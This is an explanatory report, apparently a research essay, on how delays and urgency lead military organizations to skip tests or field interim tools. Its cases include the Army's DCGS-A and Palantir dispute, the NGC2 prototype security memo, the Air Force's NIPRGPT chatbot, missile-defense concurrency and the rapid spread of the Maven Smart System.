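The managers of the developers and reviewers decide whether to move a date, and they rely on what others tell them. Suppose a tester finds that the headquarters' software misreads reports from one kind of sensor. The team leader writes that a sensor issue is being fixed, and the program manager tells the general that the risks are manageable. Each summary is defensible, but the general never learns that the software gets some reports wrong.

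It isn't clear that lateness makes people filter bad news in this way. In one experiment in the review by Kuutila and colleagues, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more responsible for doing so. That fits Austin's prediction that people become more honest about delays when the pressure is high enough. But another study in the review found that developers and testers communicated less under pressure, so they may also have fewer chances to pass on bad news.

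Testers can also meet resistance when they report a problem clearly. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, found that developers have typically finished the system before this testing begins. A serious finding may then require expensive changes. One interviewee's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Leaders later began hinting that the team's approach to testing was "unsustainable".

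Reviewers sometimes don't know how much time they have. A product manager interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics teams in companies, said product teams sometimes keep their release dates secret. A reviewer who learns the date a week beforehand can do little about a problem that would take a month to fix.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews years of research and finds that nearly every paper mentions weak organizational support for responsible AI work. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of four AI organizations, competition made deployment more urgent and limited how far staff could take their concerns up the hierarchy. Neither study isolates the effect of lateness, and the four organizations might have behaved the same way with every project on schedule. A company may also skip checks because it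 wants to release a product quickly or never hired enough reviewers.

### How an exception becomes normal

A manager who skips a check once, for a good reason, may find it easier to skip the next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 with its crew of seven. *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, summarizes her example. Engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but NASA accepted the erosion because it had caused no immediate harm on earlier flights.

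Similar habits have developed in other kinds of work. *Adverse Moral Selection* describes how serious departures from standards in hospitals can last for years, until staff no longer see them as wrong. These departures often come from pressure to perform and rarely from malice. Pilots interviewed for one of the studies in *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking* described getting used to bad weather after flying in it for days or weeks without trouble.

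A short run of good luck is weak evidence that a check was unnecessary. Suppose a team skips a security review before each of 12 releases, and each skipped review carries a 5% chance of a serious incident. The chance that all 12 releases go well is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the team is more likely than not to conclude that it never needed the review. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, 12 releases without an incident rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 22% per release.

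Austin hoped that developers would become more honest if lateness were common enough to lose its stigma. Skipping checks can also lose its stigma as it becomes common. Someone has to explain the first skipped check to a worried superior, but after several more, people may copy the explanation from the previous form.

Most of the famous examples come from investigations after a disaster, which makes the pattern look more reliable than it is. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that people find early warning signs after a major accident. Organizations that never had an accident may have had similar warnings, but nobody has looked for them. Some checks are unnecessary, and a team that drops one after years without a problem may be right, but it needs far more than 12 releases to know.

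### Money already spent

A late program has usually spent most of its budget by the time it reaches testing. Kuutila and colleagues cite research on complex projects with large overruns, in which the original work had used up the whole budget, so any rework added to the overrun. A manager with no money left to repair faults has a practical reason not to look for them.

Past spending can also distort a decision when money is available. If the headquarters has paid $40 million for its late system, that money is gone whether or not analysts start using the system on Monday. The commander should compare the benefits of using it now with the risk of an undiscovered fault and the cost of more tests. But spending $40 million and having nothing in service is hard to explain to an auditor, and putting the system into use makes the spending look like progress.

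The best experimental evidence is mildly reassuring, though it concerns whether managers persist with failing projects, not whether they skip tests. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to continue a troubled software project when time pressure was high. A manager who is short of time may cancel the project instead of forcing it into service. The analysts waiting for the system would then still be reading every report by hand, and would have even more reason to want the trial version.

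## Why do military units adopt interim tools while the main program is late?

By the summer of 2010, the U.S. Army had spent most of a decade building the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), a network of software, sensors and databases for combining intercepted calls, aerial images, informants' reports and other intelligence. The system still didn't do what American intelligence analysts in Afghanistan needed, and they could see other troops using a commercial product that seemed to do it. The product came from Palantir, a Silicon Valley company, and its strength was link analysis, which means finding connections between people, places and events scattered across many records.

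### Why units in Afghanistan didn't wait

In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, urgently requested a web-based analysis tool for every level of command there. According to a June 2012 Senate Armed Services Committee report, reproduced by GovLoop, the Army was building a cloud system for DCGS-A that could take in and store huge amounts of data, but it was behind on the tools to search and display that data. The Army seriously considered adding commercial tools to the cloud, but then turned down Flynn's request, asserting that its own tools would be ready as fast as a commercial product and just as capable. In late 2011 it told Congress that only 115 analysts in Afghanistan were using the Army's tools.

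According to Palantir's *Complaint* (2016), which opened the company's lawsuit against the Army, program officials had predicted that the cloud would reach initial operating capability in March 2011, but soldiers reported in 2013 that it had been offline for months. Palantir had reason to choose facts that helped its case. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013), the Pentagon testing office's yearly entry on the program, is a more neutral source, and it reports that the program manager stopped developing this first cloud in March 2013 and switched to a different design.

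A two-year delay is much harder on a unit at war than on a program office. A brigade's tour in Afghanistan usually lasted a year or less, so when a commander agreed to wait for the next release, his own soldiers suffered from the delay and the release mostly helped his successor. In November 2011, according to Palantir's complaint, roadside bombs killed four soldiers in less than a week during the 82nd Airborne Division's operations in Kandahar. The division asked for Palantir's software that month. Its officers wrote that hard problems took several days with the existing tools and a few hours with Palantir's. The division got approval at the end of February 2012, after the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, intervened.

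Two members of Congress, Duncan Hunter and James Moran, knew of at least 13 such requests by November 2012. Army generals said they had granted nine of the 13 (The Washington Times, 2012), but an aide to Hunter replied that some units had gone around the Army to get approval or had waited months for it. Palantir put the total at 28 by 2015 and said the Army had admitted to that number. In an Associated Press article, *Is bureaucratic red tape hindering how special ops can do its job?*, Dilanian (2015) describes six more recent requests from Army special operations units. The Army had approved two, both after members of Congress stepped in.

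The Army could acknowledge a unit's need and still refuse the tool it requested. In spring 2011, a special operations task force asked for Palantir's software because its existing system was too slow. The Army's reply, quoted in The Washington Times (2012), "validates the requirement" for real-time information sharing but "returns the request for Palantir without action". The Army sent more DCGS-A software instead.

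### The failed test of 2012

Soldiers from an infantry brigade operated DCGS-A in its main operational test at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. *Distributed Common Ground System* (2012), from the testing office DOT&E, concludes that the system was not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not survivable against cyberattack.

In a laboratory test the year before, the system had averaged 3.8 hours between failures of an essential function, far short of the required 160. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system that meets the requirement has a probability of e^(−12/160), or 93%, of completing a 12-hour shift without one. For a system that averages 3.8 hours between failures, the probability is e^(−12/3.8), or about 4%. DOT&E nevertheless judged the software mature enough to enter production in preparation for the operational test.

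A different problem appeared only in the field, where wire barriers and guarded entrances separated DCGS-A's top-secret section from its secret section. In the laboratory, a single secured door had connected them. The software that combined reports ran on the top-secret side, but most of the reports were on the secret side. Analysts therefore had to keep walking between them and passing data through a security filter, which badly reduced their ability to produce one combined picture of the enemy.

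The Army responded by leaving the top-secret section out. DOT&E judged the reduced version at least as good as the systems units already had, which was not a high standard, since units had been complaining about those systems for years. The Pentagon approved the reduced version for full deployment in December 2012, although it did not fully meet two of the program's key requirements. In a November 2013 memo, an engineer brigade still called DCGS "unstable, slow, not friendly". When TheBlaze (2014) put the memo to the Army, the Army replied that it had built soldiers' feedback into the version then in use in Afghanistan.

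### The evaluation that the Army withdrew

Palantir's software went through much less formal testing. In February 2012 Odierno ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to assess it. The command interviewed soldiers in Afghanistan and finished a favorable report on April 25. It later withdrew that report, replaced it with a version dated May and ordered all copies of the original destroyed, according to The Washington Times (2012). The second version dropped the recommendations to install more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and set up formal training for intelligence officers, as well as a paragraph on how analysts could search several databases at once.

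An Army official told colleagues in an email that the first version contained inaccuracies. Lieutenant General William Grisoli investigated and found no improper influence by the Army's intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A. But according to The Washington Times's (2012) account of his report, an official in the directorate emailed the testers on May 12 to complain about the server recommendation, and the next day the command's executive officer wrote that he was rescinding the test report. The complaint might have been correct, and testers should fix errors that a reader points out. But the directorate had a stake in the result, and destroying the first version made it harder for others to judge the changes.

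The original was a survey of users, so it could show that soldiers liked the software and found it fast, but not how often the software missed a connection or drew a false one. DOT&E wanted a test comparing DCGS-A with commercial products, but by late 2013 it and the Army had still not agreed on what the test should include.

### The Army's case against the interim tool

Army leaders objected to Palantir's software mainly because it did only a small part of DCGS-A's job, though they never claimed that DCGS-A was easier to use. Major General Harold Greene, a senior acquisition official, estimated that Palantir's software performed 8 to 10 percent of the functions DCGS-A required, The Washington Times (2013) reported. DCGS-A also had to receive data from sensors, direct the collection of intelligence and produce maps.

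That estimate makes the usual price comparison look less damning. *US Army leaders defend flawed intelligence system* (Dilanian, 2014) cites about $35 million spent on Palantir's software and $4 billion on DCGS-A, but the two sums did not buy the same thing. Still, a count of functions doesn't measure how much each one matters. If link analysis finds bombs, an analyst might reasonably prefer a product that does it well to one that has ten times as many functions but performs them badly.

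The second objection was that Palantir and DCGS-A did not share data easily. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013), a Military.com article, quotes the DCGS-A program manager, Colonel Charles Wells, as saying that Palantir organized data differently and that connecting the two systems would require fundamental changes. At the time, soldiers could move data from Palantir into DCGS-A only by hand. A brigade that adopted the interim tool could therefore work faster, but other units lost easy access to its data. Special Operations Command had found a way to import and export data between its own systems, which suggests that connecting Palantir to DCGS-A was expensive rather than impossible.

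Both the delay and the adoption of another tool are well documented in this case. One officer in the 82nd Airborne said, "Palantir actually works. When DCGS actually works, we'll be ready to use it." But in February 2015 a Special Forces intelligence officer wrote that his unit wanted Palantir because it was the best tool for the mission, and used DCGS only because it came with much-needed laptops. A unit like his might have chosen Palantir even if DCGS-A had been on time.

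The interim tool, Palantir's software, was also probably no less mature than the Army's DCGS-A. Special operations units had used it since 2009, and DCGS-A had just failed its test. The records show that nobody had rigorously tested the two against each other, but they do not show that any unit skipped a required test. Afghanistan is therefore good evidence that delay drives units to look for other tools, but weaker evidence that they accept less assurance in doing so.

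### When the interim tool became the program

Pentagon leaders had always regarded Palantir's software as an interim solution for special operations forces, according to Dilanian's 2015 article. Palantir wanted a larger role, and it sued when the Army sought a single contractor to develop the next version of DCGS-A. The courts agreed that the Army had failed to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs. The appeal ruling, summarized in Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), upheld an injunction against the Army.

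The Army then replaced DCGS-A in stages. In 2018 it ran a user test of two vendors' products for the first stage, which served battalions, then chose one and began fielding it. Soldiers found the product useful and easy to use, but the test unit lacked mature procedures and had not trained together for long enough. The Army agreed to demonstrate its fixes with an operational unit. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019) explains that the Army planned the demonstration for June 2019 at Fort Bragg but postponed it because the network was unstable. The Army was still looking for a suitable unit when DOT&E wrote the report.

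Palantir won the contract for the second stage, a cloud system that gathers intelligence from hundreds of sources. The Army planned an operational test for October 2022, but DOT&E refused to approve the test plan. The testers would have collected interviews, surveys and screenshots, which could not establish whether the system imported each source accurately. The Army held the event anyway as a "customer test", a less formal trial. Users' experience suggested that the advanced tools might work well with an adequate database, but the system had limited ability to import the required data.

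According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for fiscal 2023, the Army completed no operational test in fiscal 2022 or 2023. It had made the system available to users without formally fielding it. Security testers had found vulnerabilities in the cloud portion, and the Army said it had dealt with them but had not verified the fixes. The equipment that units take into the field and the link that moves data between classification levels had not gone through any security testing.

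A check was clearly postponed in this second stage, but schedule delay doesn't explain the postponement well. DOT&E had been recommending since 2014 that the Army acquire automated ways to collect and analyze test data for systems like this one, and the Army still had none, so a program with years to spare would have had the same trouble. The distinction between making a system available and fielding it resembles the one between a pilot and a deployment, because analysts can come to depend on software whatever the Army calls it. The Army kept buying the system, which it renamed the Army Intelligence Data Platform. Defense Daily's *Palantir Receives $34 Million Software Order For Army Intelligence Data Platform* reports on the third delivery order.

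### A planned bridge for the Army's battlefield network

The Army was more deliberate with the network that commanders use to direct their forces. It adopted an interim tool, Command and Control Fix (C2 Fix), and said from the start that a successor would follow. That successor, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), combines radios, computers, a shared store of data and applications, some of which use AI. GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) describes how the two are related.

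C2 Fix consists mostly of commercial equipment and parts from existing programs, including antennas lifted by drones and handheld devices that show soldiers their location. The Army fielded it to three divisions and part of a fourth. In trials with several divisions in 2024 and 2025, testers found that the commercial kits held up poorly in mud and rough terrain, and recommended strengthening and waterproofing them. The software that gives C2 Fix users a shared picture of the battlefield is explicitly a stopgap until NGC2 is fully in place.

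Army officials told GAO that C2 Fix was an immediate response to lessons from the war in Ukraine and a "down payment" on NGC2. They did not cite lateness as a reason. NGC2 would be hard to call late, because the Army has only a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and no detailed schedule of which units will receive it each year after fiscal 2027.

### The September 2025 security memo

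Anduril, a company that makes military drones and software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build an NGC2 prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks after the award. On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that its security was so poor that the system should be treated as "very high risk".

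BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries Reuters' account of the memo, lists three main faults:

- Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need to know.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so nobody could trace misuse.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One of them had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others under review each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

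Chiulli concluded in the memo that an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetected access. Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which does not contradict Chiulli's complaints about the wider system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities.

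Garciga's view has considerable merit. Reviewers who find no faults in an early prototype probably have not looked hard. Here an official with the authority to object examined the system within months of the contract and objected in writing. At one live-fire exercise, soldiers used the prototype to direct 26 howitzer missions while crews with the old equipment worked alongside them, so the old system was available if the new one failed.

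Even so, anyone reading the design could have seen, without a field trial, that it lacked access controls and activity logs. Loading outside applications before assessing them also reverses the usual order and puts the people whose data is already in the system at risk. The argument that prototypes are for finding faults is persuasive only if someone independent confirms the repairs before units depend on the system.

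There is little public evidence on that point. The Army tested Anduril's version with the 4th Infantry Division in a monthly series called Ivy Sting, which began in August 2025. After an event in January and February 2026, Army evaluators reported progress in every layer of the system but noted that they had not tested its communications at full capacity. They listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. Security testing was therefore unfinished five months after the memo, though Anduril may well have fixed the September faults and the testers may have had new threats in mind.

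Meanwhile the Army was preparing to expand NGC2. In March 2026 it awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, which also covers other work. In May the 4th Infantry Division completed a larger exercise called Ivy Mass. In June the Army chose Anduril's software as the common data layer for NGC2, including for the 25th Infantry Division, which had been testing a rival version from Lockheed Martin on C2 Fix equipment. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) places that choice a month before Project Convergence Capstone 6, the exercise meant to assess the division's prototype in combat-like conditions. The Army therefore chose the data layer before its most realistic test, although it can still change the applications that run on it.

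GAO's main concern in August was whether the Army could afford to equip everyone. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 but had not estimated the system's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs more than $1 billion, so equipping 11 divisions at that price would cost more than $11 billion, not including the corps. GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and a full cost estimate, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

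The Army also plans to get rid of some of its old network equipment over 30 months. That will save money and spare units from maintaining two systems, but it will gradually remove the fallback that made the early trials fairly safe. Some C2 Fix equipment will stay as part of NGC2, so units will keep parts of the interim tool permanently.

The early use of the prototype and the postponed security assessments are documented in this case, but a schedule delay is not. Army officials did feel urgency because they believed the service was modernizing too slowly for modern war, but no missed delivery date forced soldiers to use the prototype.

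### NIPRGPT, a stopgap that the Air Force retired

In June 2024, the Air Force introduced NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory built from commercial models and put on the military's unclassified network. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT were already popular, and leaders worried that people would paste sensitive material into them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops a secure, approved tool instead. Officials called NIPRGPT an "experimental bridge".

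NIPRGPT had an authorization to operate. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes independent security assessments and extensive attacks by a certified Pentagon red team on the models and the infrastructure. The system logged and audited every interaction, which the NGC2 prototype in Chiulli's memo could not do. Users could enter controlled unclassified information, but not classified, personal, medical or export-controlled data.

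These were mainly security checks, and users are responsible under the FAQ for catching any false answers. Despite the authorization, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its own networks in April 2025, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance.

The chatbot still spread quickly. More than 80,000 airmen and Space Force members tried it in the first three months, and over 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end of 2025. A spokesperson called this period its development and pilot phase, although "pilot" usually describes a smaller trial.

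The Air Force announced that it would close NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, even though lock-in might have been expected with that many users. The announcement came when the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot for the whole department, on December 9. The Air Force had always planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026 and moved the date forward to match the end of the contract. NIPRGPT's users had a working successor backed by the department's leadership, and most office tasks, such as summarizing a document, move easily from one chatbot to another. The analysts in Afghanistan had no comparable replacement because the Army's own tools kept falling short.

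NIPRGPT shows that an organization can withdraw a popular interim tool when it sets an end date and a replacement arrives, although it is not a case of delay, since there is no record that it stood in for a late program. The Air Force handled the withdrawal rather badly. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks' notice and no export tool, and that their files would not transfer automatically. Anyone with important work that existed only in NIPRGPT therefore had to copy it out before December 31. The Air Force's AI office acknowledged that the replacement, GenAI.mil, might not meet every need and promised more guidance.

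## What happens when a military prototype is put into service before its tests are finished?

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding a defense against long-range missiles by 2004. The Missile Defense Agency was still developing the system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. The system launches interceptors from silos in Alaska and California, and each interceptor releases a kill vehicle that is supposed to steer itself into an incoming warhead in space. To meet the deadline, the agency developed, built and fielded the system at the same time, and put the first interceptors into silos in 2004.

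The agency later began delivering interceptors with a new version of the kill vehicle before that version had hit a target in any test. The first two attempts, in January and December 2010, failed. Investigators traced the December failure to the design of the guidance unit, so the interceptors already delivered had the same fault. The agency halted deliveries. In April 2012, GAO reported that the cost of confirming that the new version worked had grown from $236 million to about $1 billion. The new version first hit a target in June 2014.

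The president set a deadline because he wanted some protection soon. In 2004 that argument had some merit, since even a poor defense might stop a warhead or make an attacker hesitate. It is a weaker argument for rushing the new version, because older interceptors were already in their silos. Neither the deadline nor the later rush was forced by a program running late.

### Why a late-found fault costs so much

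Concurrency means building and fielding a system while engineers are still developing it. It can save years if the design is sound, but if the design has a serious fault, every unit built before anyone noticed needs repair.

Suppose a program builds two missiles a month and holds its first realistic flight test a year after production starts. The test reveals a fault that costs $3 million to repair in each finished missile. The program must now spend $72 million to repair 24 missiles, and it must also correct the design. If it had held the test before starting production, it would have paid only to correct the design.

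Whether the risk was worth taking depends on how likely such a fault was. At a probability of 10%, the expected repair bill is $7.2 million, which could be a fair price for having missiles a year earlier. At 50%, the expected bill is $36 million, and there is an even chance that the early missiles don't work. Concurrency is a bad bet with immature technology because faults are more likely.

The repair bill also leaves out the cost of stopping and restarting a factory. The Army and Navy paused production of their shared hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, after early flight tests revealed problems. Navy officials told GAO that the resulting swings in demand made it hard for the contractor to keep a steady workforce. According to DefenseScoop, the contractor has not had the same people in the same jobs from one production run to the next, so it learns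 less from each.

Some programs overlap testing and production to avoid a production gap between prototyping and fielding. The Air Force plans to buy extra hypersonic cruise missiles for this reason, and it will start buying them before flight tests have demonstrated everything the missile is meant to do. To reach the first flight on time, the program is also testing parts while it completes the design, and it may have to redesign any important part that fails.

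The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford is an extreme case. The Navy began building it before completing the design, and the ship left on its second deployment in June 2025. Yet the Navy has postponed the end of initial operational testing from March 2025 to February 2028, more than ten years after delivery. The extra time will let testers complete a key demonstration of how rapidly the ship can launch and land aircraft. GAO warns that problems found so late could require expensive changes to carriers already in operation.

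Two deployments are evidence that the Ford can do useful work. But a crew on deployment usually has no reason to push the launch equipment to its limit, and a commander may avoid situations where it might fail.

### The Army's hypersonic battery

The Army's Long Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, fires the shared missile from land-based launchers. The first battery has four launchers and eight missiles. GAO's July 2026 assessment and DefenseScoop's account of it describe the status of each of the three planned batteries.

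| Battery | Delivery | Testing of its missile |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fielding began at the end of 2025, and full delivery was due in early 2026 at the earliest, over two years late | A complete flight test from the Army's launcher succeeded in late 2024 |
| Second | Expected in early 2027, after missile delays of at least six months | Includes a modified missile that had not flown by January 2026 |
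| Third | The Army says it will be on time | The Navy had not finalized the missile's design by January 2026 |

The first battery was late largely because the missile kept having trouble in tests, and the two services held up production until it flew successfully. Here, the Army was late because it waited for a test, which is the opposite of the pattern in which a late program fields an untested weapon.

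However, soldiers played only a minimal part in the 2024 test, so its findings and the design changes that followed did not include their feedback. A single success is also weak statistical evidence. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, it rules out only a failure rate above 95%, with 95% confidence, though engineers can add evidence from component tests and in-flight measurements.

The Army and Navy conducted another flight test in March 2026, within the period they had planned for testing the second battery's modified missile. GAO does not give the result. If the modified missile flew then, the Army has most of a year to correct faults before delivery. GAO is more concerned about the third battery, because the Army plans to field that battery's missile design before the Navy does and may have little time to test it. The Army replied that it will use whichever design is current at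 the time and keep testing newer ones. This plan is reasonable if the design it uses has already been flight-tested.

Software and security work is also unfinished. The program delivered less software than planned, partly because it completed fewer tests, which gave it fewer chances to find problems. Security exercises in 2020 and 2025 found no repeated vulnerabilities, but the program's cybersecurity strategy was still under review in 2026, and the Army said it would better protect the battery it had already fielded.

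With another system, a radar for its Patriot air defenses, the Army has limited the repairs it would face if it discovered a fault late. It placed two radars in Guam before initial operational capability, which it expects in the summer of 2027. Soldiers there report on how they use the radars, and engineers run simulations with the data before tests on a range. If a fault appears, the Army will have to repair those two radars and any others the factory has finished by then.

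### How Maven became a targeting system

Engineers can correct every copy of a program with one update, so concurrency looks cheaper in software, but an update can't reverse a decision someone has already made using faulty output. This matters a great deal for the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program the US military uses to find and strike targets.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, label and track objects in surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, once led the project. He recalled that people who watch a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, so the first goal was for AI to tell them where to look. The job has since grown, as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines many sources of data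 on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends weapons. Its users can go from a detection to a plan of attack without leaving the software.

The name Maven causes some confusion because it is used for both a program and a product. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Project Maven among several offices. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that one official complained lawmakers were holding this up. In 2023, according to Palantir, the project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, and became a program of record called Maven. The Maven Smart System is a separate product with its own contract, so the NGA program's status did not determine the product's.

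That contract, awarded in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* describes its purpose as moving the system quickly from prototype to production. The contract began with a $153 million order for more software licenses. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that it would expand use to thousands of people at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. "Production" here means the Pentagon was buying the software in quantity, which isn't evidence that anyone had finished testing it.

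In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion to meet expected demand. All the combatant commands now use Maven, and James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran began during that period, and Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

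That is about 340 targets a day. If the AI had misidentified 1% of them and no human had caught the mistakes, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing. The 1% is only an illustration, because officials have not published an error rate. Their statements also don't show how much Maven contributed to choosing each target. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it would be wrong to conclude that AI was running the war.

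### Did a delay push Maven into service?

The best evidence for delay comes from the Marine Corps. According to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*, it approved an AI-enabled command system in March 2025 to meet an urgent request from one of its large combat formations. In August it bought Maven licenses for selected units. The request resembles those Army units sent from Afghanistan. The Marine request shows that the formation lacked something it needed, but not that a program to supply it was running late.

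Delays in a larger program may have contributed to Maven's adoption. The Pentagon has tried for years to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its services, a plan it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Because that network was unfinished, commanders had more reason to adopt Maven, which already worked for them. Maven is now taking over part of the work planned for that network.

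Other causes of Maven's growth are easier to document. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Maven is growing because people like it. Mazol linked its growth in 2026 to the war, and Pentagon leaders have pressed for faster adoption of AI. Many commands would probably have wanted Maven even if every other program had been on schedule.

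### The September 2026 deadline

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. His memo set almost two dozen tasks. He argued that the new status would bring stable funding and clear accountability and "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

The Pentagon still had to make the change of status after the memo, though press reports sometimes treated the memo itself as the change. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted an official saying the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Eight days before the deadline, Harper described the transition only as something Feinberg had directed. On October 21, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported wider access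 for Marines without mentioning the new status. The public record therefore does not show whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Feinberg had allowed the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate to change the timeline if any task would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". This makes sense in wartime, when an administrative change shouldn't shut down a system that commands are using. It also means the testing standards could arrive late if applying them would interrupt service, while the software continued to spread.

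The Pentagon requested money to widen access to Maven before there was proof that the transition was complete. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion for this purpose, which exceeds the ceiling on the whole contract through 2029.

The memo's supporters have a good argument about training. Probasco explained that the military services don't really start organizing training and maintenance for a system until it is a program of record, which she thinks is why Maven had no formal training. But she also thinks Maven became so successful because it had "very little structure", and that earlier program status would have slowed its growth. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes her as worrying that the new status could stifle innovation.

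The Army was catching up on training when Feinberg signed the memo. It held a week-long course for instructors in late February 2026. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said in a U.S. Army article that Maven was reaching users so fast that the Army had to train them as soon as it could. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands on October 1 and put training materials online, but said it would publish an implementation plan separately.

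### Which checks on Maven are public?

Officials promoting Maven cite the number of users, the number of targets and the hours saved, but they have not included results from an operational test. The military has used Maven in live-fire exercises, which can reveal a lot about a system if someone records how often its detections were wrong. Without such records, an exercise mostly shows that the software ran and that the staff could work with it.

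It is also unclear whether Maven is on the oversight list of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The office has a say in how programs on the list are tested, and it used that power when it refused to approve the Army's plan for testing the successor to DCGS-A. In spring 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page offered a public list dated May 14. Only people with a military access card can open the newer DOT&E *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated July 2, so the public can't use it to check Maven's current status.

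The office's older findings have become harder to find too. On July 30 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group that has archived the files, found in mid-August that they were still online for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO says the removal appears to break federal laws that require these reports to be public. The office has also lost more than half its staff.

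Maven has an authorizing official, who decides whether to accept its security risk. That duty belonged to NGA, but Feinberg's memo transfers it to the research and engineering directorate, which is also helping to run the transition. The directorate would then have a stake in keeping Maven on schedule while also deciding whether its security risk is acceptable. NGA also authorized Maven while running parts of it, but a separate official would find it easier to refuse authorization.

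A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously, suspected that because of the rush "there's probably a lot of flaws in there on the security side". This was a guess, and the official named no particular flaw. When DefenseScoop asked the combatant commands about the transition, Transportation Command said it had no concerns and Northern Command expected no disruption. Most of the others declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. The Pentagon can reasonably keep weaknesses in a system used in a war secret and still disclose whether an independent test took place.

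At a conference covered in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley called authorization, the permission to test and operate software on military networks, one of the "clear bottlenecks". The process from announcing a need to authorization can take 18 months, and his office is trying out AI tools to speed up approvals. A faster review could be just as thorough if the time now goes into waiting and paperwork, but he didn't say how the 18 months are spent.

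NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. A US authorization doesn't cover the alliance's classified networks, so NATO has to accredit the system separately for use on them. Neither kind of security accreditation would show how often Maven mistakes one object for another.

The answer also depends on how people use the system. Another former official quoted by DefenseScoop distinguished between a platform that suggests targets for humans to review and one from which commanders direct the attack. The official thought that program status could move Maven toward the second use. Staff are also now adding logistics, supply and budget data. Each use needs its own evidence, because a test of the 2017 imagery tools would provide little evidence about weapons recommendations.

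The public may not learn much more soon. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office on President Trump's order and redesigned the office's website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the office to publish more, as it had in the past.

Commanders also have fewer alternatives to fall back on. Stanley said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. If a test next year found a serious fault, commanders would have to decide whether to keep using Maven during the repair or return to systems their staff may no longer have.

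## What was left out when late public and banking software went live?

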